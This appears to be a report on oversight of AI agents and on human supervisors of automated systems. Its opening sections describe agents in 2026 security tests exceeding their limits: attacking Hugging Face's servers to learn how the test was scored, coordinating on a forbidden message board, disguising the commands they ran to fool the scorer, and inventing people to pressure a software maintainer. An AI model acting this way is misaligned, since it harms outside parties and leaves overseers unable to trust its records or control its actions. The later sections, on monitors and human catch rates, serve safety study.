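Less is known about Google, but according to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the company's Gemini 4 safety report includes results of monitor tests on artificial attacks, as do documents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

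### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

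The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role.

METR studied what the agents did but not how OpenAI responded. Most of the evidence on who noticed the agents' actions, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI, particularly its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

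OpenAI had general security software watching for unusual activity on the research network and its accounts, but no monitor reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It had also left out Auto-review and the filters that protect its public products, to measure the models' full abilities. The 99.9% coverage reported in March was a share of coding traffic, so it offered no assurance about agents in a security test.

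The security software and OpenAI's staff did pick up several warning signs:

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents in a security test that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
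| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

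Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and OpenAI credited it in a July disclosure with detecting and containing the intrusion. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after its agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers, and concerned a different attack, on OpenAI's internal systems. The investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

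The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the people who investigated it correctly traced the activity to the agents but let the test continue. More alarms would therefore not have been enough. Of the five steps of oversight, OpenAI succeeded at observing the problem but failed at judgement and escalation. Some staff knew about the message board, but the leaders who could have recognised its importance did not.

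#### Would a reasoning monitor have helped?

OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Others raised the same concern in their reasoning and refused to take part.

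The estimate may still be too favourable. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall on this kind of behaviour, so the incident is no longer a fair test of how the monitor would handle something new. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the estimate either. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of METR's work that the work did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

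OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of its later Astra, it requires them for all tool use. The monitors are connected to a system that aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

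Under the second rule, the test stops unless someone can show that nothing is wrong, whereas in June it continued unless someone decided to stop it. The June responders had found that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test if the alert had received the highest severity rating. OpenAI is developing clearer criteria for those ratings, and rules on who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

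An hour from detection to pause is much less than it took in July, but agents can do a lot in that time. The agents on the message board exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, an average of more than 500 an hour. OpenAI is therefore also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it alerts do not respond.

#### Reading the transcripts

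The investigation was itself an after-the-fact review. Three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI, and the record was so large that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The first sets of transcripts they received were incomplete. OpenAI supplied a broader set after they pointed this out, but it still lacked a small part of the activity.

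In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent also made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. These were small trials that were easy to notice, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the original records afterwards. The deception was mostly aimed at the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But reviewers who rely on a transcript assume that the agent could not alter it, which was not true in these cases.

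OpenAI reviewed older transcripts and found problems that had started in training. During one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their tools and the systems around them. Serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also became more common. Axios notes that some agents had received rewards after using unintended methods, which could have taught the model to use them again. These warning signs were in the transcripts before July, but OpenAI measured them only after the break-in.

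### The incident in AISI's own tests

AISI had a similar problem later the same month. It was testing seven models on a security challenge in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the models' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

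In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected that some code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither person was involved in supervising AISI's agents. The institute found no harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

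AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. The team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. It then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers.

The unsanctioned behaviour started on 25 July and continued for up to three days before anyone at AISI noticed. Most of AISI's delay came before its first alert, and its staff stopped the test as soon as they understood what was happening. OpenAI lost weeks after its first warnings, and its on-call staff left the test running even after tracing the cause in June. A purpose-built monitor would therefore address AISI's problem more directly than OpenAI's.

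AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It paused its riskiest security tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, changed how it designs tests and added monitoring intended to flag or block actions outside a test's scope as they happen. By then it was also able to resume most of its evaluations. In a separate analysis of the model's behaviour, AISI (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

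## How many errors do human supervisors catch?

In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to find out how often people stop a dangerous command. The testers worked in an environment built for a coding study, and knew the study was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

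| | Classifier blocked | Classifier approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, if either could have stopped a command. Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have stopped very few additional commands, while requiring a prompt for every action.

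People are most useful as a second check when they catch what the first check misses. These testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. The second figure is rough because it is based on six commands. But even if the testers had done equally well on both groups, they and the classifier together would have caught only 90.6% of the commands.

The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

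The setting was harder for people than ordinary work in some ways. The code was unfamiliar, and the testers had nothing to lose if it broke. Because the project was invented, they also had little of a real user's main advantage, which is knowing what he or she agreed to. That knowledge matters because most of the classifier's mistakes that Anthropic examined in real sessions were about consent. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

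The experiment tested only blatantly dangerous commands, and Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for either side. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results a week before making auto mode the default on several plans. The result of 800 to 6 is too lopsided for these problems to reverse it for such commands, but the 13.6% is a much less reliable guide to how often developers catch mistakes in their own projects.

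### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of commands if one in 500 were dangerous.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of single commands. This suggests that people read and object when the question is about what they want done. The 39% is not a catch rate, however, since users may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

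Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that learns from a user's past approvals could therefore treat fatigue as preference.

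Users cannot judge some prompts, however alert they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

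### Why attention fades

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recounts it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of the situation, which leaves the operator least prepared when stepping in matters most.

Someone who has approved 50 of an agent's commands has to work out which folder is open and which database is live before judging the fifty-first, whereas a programmer who had typed the commands would already know. According to the same paper, experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts. For example, they treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, an assumption that fails whenever the agent has edited the tests.

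People also find it hard to keep watching for rare events. Psychologists call this sustained attention *vigilance*, and it declines with fatigue, interruptions and a heavy caseload. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits that pattern. But the testers may also have inferred from 50 harmless prompts, reasonably but wrongly, that approving was safe.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their distinction between complacency, a tendency to rely on the automated system, and automation bias, a tendency to adopt its advice without an independent check. Parasuraman and Manzey explained both by how people divide limited attention. On this account, an operator who checks a system less after it has been right 500 times in a row is not necessarily lazy, because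 other work now needs their attention more.

Sending people more cases can therefore make supervision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because routine cases use up the attention reviewers need to catch a dangerous one. Suppose the first guard escalates 90% of dangerous actions to a fresh reviewer who blocks 17% of those escalated, while the second escalates all of them to a tired reviewer who blocks 5%. The first arrangement stops about 15% of dangerous actions and the second stops 5%.

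### Telling errors apart and being ready to object

A supervisor who lets an error through may have failed to see anything wrong, or may have had doubts and approved it anyway. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate the two. The theory gives each supervisor a *sensitivity*, written *d*′, which is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and a *response bias* or criterion, written *c*, which is how much evidence the supervisor wants before objecting. (This sensitivity is different from the doctors' word for recall.)

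Both can be worked out from recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*, with formulas that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out:

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*r*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*), and *c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*r*) + Φ⁻¹(*f*)].

Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A supervisor who objects to right and wrong outputs equally often has a *d*′ of 0. A positive *c* means the supervisor is reluctant to object.

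Anthropic's experiment gives only *r*. If the testers had rejected 3% of harmless prompts, as users in general do, their *d*′ would have been about 0.8, which is poor but better than guessing. If they had rejected 13.6% of harmless prompts, their *d*′ would have been 0. The decline over a session is ambiguous for the same reason. Testers may have stopped seeing the danger, which calls for rest or clearer prompts, or stopped bothering to object, which calls for fewer prompts.

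*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both rates. The participants worked outside the software industry and supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required. People who approved every action separately blocked 59.6% of this overreach and 5.9% of the required actions. The formulas give a *d*′ of about 1.8 and a *c* of about 0.66 for these group averages, so this group could tell the actions apart fairly well but was reluctant to block them. With the same *d*′ and a neutral *c*, it would have blocked 82% of the overreach, but also 18% of the required actions.

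Several differences may explain why these people did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They saw plain-language descriptions of familiar actions, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and the session was too short for much fatigue.

Participants did not catch more overreach when they had fewer prompts to review. In a second group, a model approved eight of the required actions and passed the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven that were overreach. Participants in this group approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action.

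Participants in a third group wrote standing rules for four categories of action before the day began. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about under those rules. This group blocked only about 40% of all overreach, although its members felt as much in control as the other participants. The researcher added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other groups is not fully randomised.

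How ready a supervisor ought to be to object depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. The best policy is to object when the evidence is at least this many times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a harmless one:

((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of a needless block / cost of a miss),

where *b* is the base rate. If one action in 500 is dangerous and a miss costs 100 times as much as a needless block, the threshold is about 5, so the supervisor should want fairly strong evidence. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.5, and the supervisor should block actions that are more likely to be harmless than not. People who see few errors and hear complaints about every delay may settle on a threshold that suits the first case when they are really in the second.

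*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that an overall accuracy score can hide such a shift. Two analysts may be right equally often even though one's mistakes are mostly missed errors and the other's are mostly false alarms.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Radiologists are good subjects for experiments on automation bias because researchers can determine the right answer from tissue samples or years of follow-up. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each case came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, and some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

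When the suggestions were correct, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced readers were right only 19.8% of the time, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. The gap includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

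In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median recall fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer pauses per second on these cases.

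The readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, up from 21%. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers conclude that people can dismiss a false mark more easily than they can find an unmarked cancer, and they advise toolmakers to reduce misses first. They also warn against simply adding marks, because the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

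The readers flagged fewer cases in both groups, possibly because they had become less willing to object in the second round, whatever the tool displayed. The study cannot rule this out because all ten readers worked unaided first. The tool was also wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in a clinic. Readers who are used to a more reliable tool might rely on it more.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used a stricter measure and found a lower rate. Pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. In another 29, correct advice led them to abandon a wrong one. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it is not directly comparable with rates based only on wrong suggestions. Time pressure did not make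 changes from a right judgement to a wrong one more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Supervisors can read an image correctly and still act on a system's error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents in breast imaging received misleading risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. Scoring only their reading of the image would not have detected these errors.

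### Doctors given faulty advice by language models

A language model can give a doctor reasons and references along with its answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 written questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer and cited sources from a system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

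Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help. Of their 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. When a physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

That average combines two very different rates. The physicians had all committed to the right answer beforehand. When they thought that none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one source did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because the researchers did not assign the sources at random, and a physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read the sources more generously. The number of cases is also small.

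*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that randomly assigned physicians trained in AI to receive either sound advice or advice that contained errors. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of the medical evidence, the errors misled the physicians even though consulting the language model was voluntary.

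People's reported trust is a poor guide to what they will do. Participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, most of them nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. The dermatologists were judging images in their own specialty, which probably made the advice easier to check.

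### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone.

People working with a system can be more accurate than they are alone but still less accurate than the system alone. Physicians did better with CORA's help than without it, answering 82.6% of questions correctly, but CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time on the 192 questions that three physicians rated. The two figures cover slightly different sets of questions.

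Simple arithmetic shows why adding a person can lower accuracy. Suppose a system is right in a share *a* of cases, and a person corrects a share *r* of its wrong answers but spoils a share *f* of its right ones. Accuracy then becomes

*a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *af*,

which is an improvement only if *r* / *f* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*). For a system that is right 90% of the time, the person must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Someone who corrects half of the system's errors and spoils 6% of its correct answers makes it slightly worse. At 99% accuracy, the required ratio is 99. A better system therefore needs a more discerning supervisor, although its errors may well be harder to spot.

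The formula gives all errors equal weight. When missing an error does much more harm than making a needless correction, as when the error would delete a database, a human supervisor can be worth having even if overall accuracy falls.

MIT Sloan reports that people and AI worked best together when the people already outperformed the AI, and on tasks that involved creating content. The experiments predate today's models, which outperform people on more tasks, so the first condition now holds less often. Most of the experiments also tested people making decisions with advice, which is a different job from supervising an agent that acts on its own.

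Newer medical trials mostly fit the pattern. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) found that doctors improved whether they consulted AI before or after forming an opinion, but again they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. These trials used written cases, so someone had already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include, which is much of a doctor's work in a clinic.

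Results are better for finding things in images. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that 12 radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women detected cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more time looking at the regions that contained lesions. Large randomised screening trials have also found that AI support improves detection.

Organisations may add a human supervisor for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by psychologists, notes strong evidence that people accept an AI system more readily when a human is involved. That confidence is misplaced if the human rarely catches errors.

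### Does relying on AI erode skill?

If Bainbridge was right about skill, a supervisor who relies on automation for long enough gets worse at working without it. Colonoscopy offers a direct test because doctors can use software that highlights possible growths in the bowel, then switch it off.

A Polish study compared doctors' unassisted examinations before and after they began to use such software routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs confirmation, because other changes between the two periods, such as a different mix of patients, could have caused the drop.

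Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used detection software, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
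| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After allowing for differences between individual doctors, the researchers found that neither group's rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall of roughly five points, to a detection rate of about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Most doctors also did only 100 to 300 examinations with the software, and years of use might have a different effect. The two studies do not settle whether skill loss is common, and neither involves supervising an AI agent.

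### Explanations, training and warnings

Explanations reduced automation bias in one experiment but did not remove it in another. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: unaided, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of the altered cases when they saw the advice alone before deciding, and in 17.8% when they also had the heatmap.

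The heatmap always came in the last round, so practice with the same images may account for part of the improvement. In another randomised study, described in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In a further study described there, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation probably helps most when it makes a mistake easy to see, as when a heatmap highlights healthy tissue, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as CORA's citations can.

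Forming an opinion before seeing a rating does not seem to be enough to stop radiologists from accepting a wrong one. When the radiologists in a study by Pesapane's team had already reached a correct rating and then saw a wrong one, they switched to it in 33.9% of cases, almost as often as when they saw the wrong rating first. Forming an opinion first is common advice, and the team itself recommends it as part of a safer routine.

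Training and experience gave only partial protection. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had training in AI but were still misled. In Milan, the least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, though each group had only two people.

General warnings seem to do little. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. A warning about a particular answer is more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. The treatment group saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, and a traffic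 light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9 points).

The traffic light reminded physicians to be careful and also showed them which answers to doubt. It was in effect an automatic monitor that escalated suspicious cases to a person, and the improvement depends on how well the three models detected the errors. The trial did not test the reminder and the light separately.

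### Where people add the most

People did best where they had information or skill that the system lacked. In Yan's simulation, people asked to approve every action blocked 79% of attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of attempts to phone the airport and confirm a flight. The task had authorised neither action, so a strict answer key counts the approved phone calls as errors, but many users would be glad of the call and alarmed by the announcement.

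Automatic checks for coding agents often fail when a request doesn't state its limits. The person who wrote the request can decide in a few seconds whether they meant to allow an action, if the approval prompt describes the action's effect and not just a line of code. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that users can make this judgment, since they review a plan while they can still easily change what the agent is about to do.

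## How has supervision worked in breast screening and in driving?

Experiments on human supervisors usually last a few hours, and the participants often know they are being tested. Breast screening and driving offer evidence from years of ordinary use. In screening, radiologists who work with AI find more cancers without raising more false alarms. In driving, US investigators have identified more than 200 crashes in which a car under partial automation hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.

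### When one radiologist is enough

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Double reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than a single reading, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. It also doubles the radiologists' work, nearly all of which is reading healthy women's mammograms, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

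The trial's software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In earlier studies, the highest-scoring tenth contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening detected. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

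If a tenth of examinations get a second reading, radiologists do 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer. In the trial's interim analysis of about 80,000 women, the AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the comparison group's 83,231. These totals include the meetings where radiologists discuss difficult cases.

In MASAI, a radiologist who read alone had no colleague to catch a mistake and could see the AI's score from the start, so a low score might have encouraged a quick look. The trial's organisers limited the risk by allowing only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone. The software marked suspicious areas only on examinations that scored 8 or more, and radiologists first read those without the marks. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, radiologists were instructed to call the woman back for more tests unless the AI was obviously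 wrong.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
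| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screenings. They tend to be more aggressive, and a radiologist could have spotted some of them earlier. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the uncertainty range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers, and it narrowly did.

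The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two-year follow-up, and others might never have made the woman ill. Each extra cancer found at screening raises the share, even if it did not need treatment.

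*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes a more favourable view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Either way, the trial is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two for most women without missing more cancers. The trial is weaker evidence about other clinics because it used one AI system and one make of scanner, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience.

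Newer software may not find many more of the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one on past examinations. The later version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave their top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

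### Alerting radiologists after they have decided

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, also recorded what happened when radiologists and the AI disagreed. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the software's two functions in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, nearly 60% of the total, as normal, and radiologists could see the tag before they read the image. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5%, but radiologists did not see this at first. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

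Two radiologists still read every image, and if either found one suspicious, the case went to a conference. The table shows what happened after disagreements in the screening of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

| | AI suspicious, radiologist had said normal | AI normal, a radiologist suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Sent to the conference | 1,077 | 8,032 |
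| Women called back for tests | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers | 204 | 20 |
| Women called back per cancer | 2.7 | 95 |

An alert appeared in roughly one examination in 117. Radiologists changed their minds after 48% of the alerts, and 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say they would otherwise have been missed. The other radiologist might have caught a few, but most would probably have been missed, because they amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the study's overall gain in cancers found.

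Nobody yet knows how often the radiologists were wrong to dismiss an alert. They dismissed 1,156 alerts, and if 2% of the women concerned had cancer, about 23 of those dismissals were wrong. Follow-up over two to three years should show the actual number.

The right-hand column shows people correcting the AI. For every cancer that radiologists found among the "normal" examinations, 95 women had to come back for tests. The researchers calculated that if no person had read these examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. That calculation cannot include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

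The normal tag may also have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, 30 seconds on those with no verdict and 99 seconds on those that the AI rated highly suspicious. Among examinations that the AI classified as normal, radiologists using the software found 1.3 cancers per 10,000, and those using other software found 2.3. But both groups sent about 5% of these examinations to the conference, and radiologists made complacent by the tag would probably have sent fewer. The difference in detection rates is based on only 45 cancers, so chance could account for much of it.

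After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group. Slightly fewer women in the AI group had to come back for tests. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous.

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose which software to use for each examination. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switched to another program for the difficult ones, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. This left more cancers in the comparison group, so the researchers had to change their analysis. MASAI is the stronger study of whether AI helps because it used random assignment, but PRAIM shows more about how it helps.

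Some programmes hide the AI's result from radiologists while they read the image, so that it cannot bias them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI read each image independently and could send it to the conference even if both radiologists had passed it. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers in that study than two radiologists did, and called back 4% fewer women.

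### Who supervises a car?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Gives warnings or brief help, or controls either steering or speed | Drives |
| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | Watches the road all the time and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when the system asks |
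| 4 | Drives in a limited area or set of conditions, and can stop safely unaided | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives everywhere | Nothing |

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) need constant human attention, so they are Level 2 systems. Their drivers watch the system rather than approve its actions. A Level 3 system must detect that it is reaching its limits early enough to hand control to the driver, much as a classifier defers to a person when its confidence is low.

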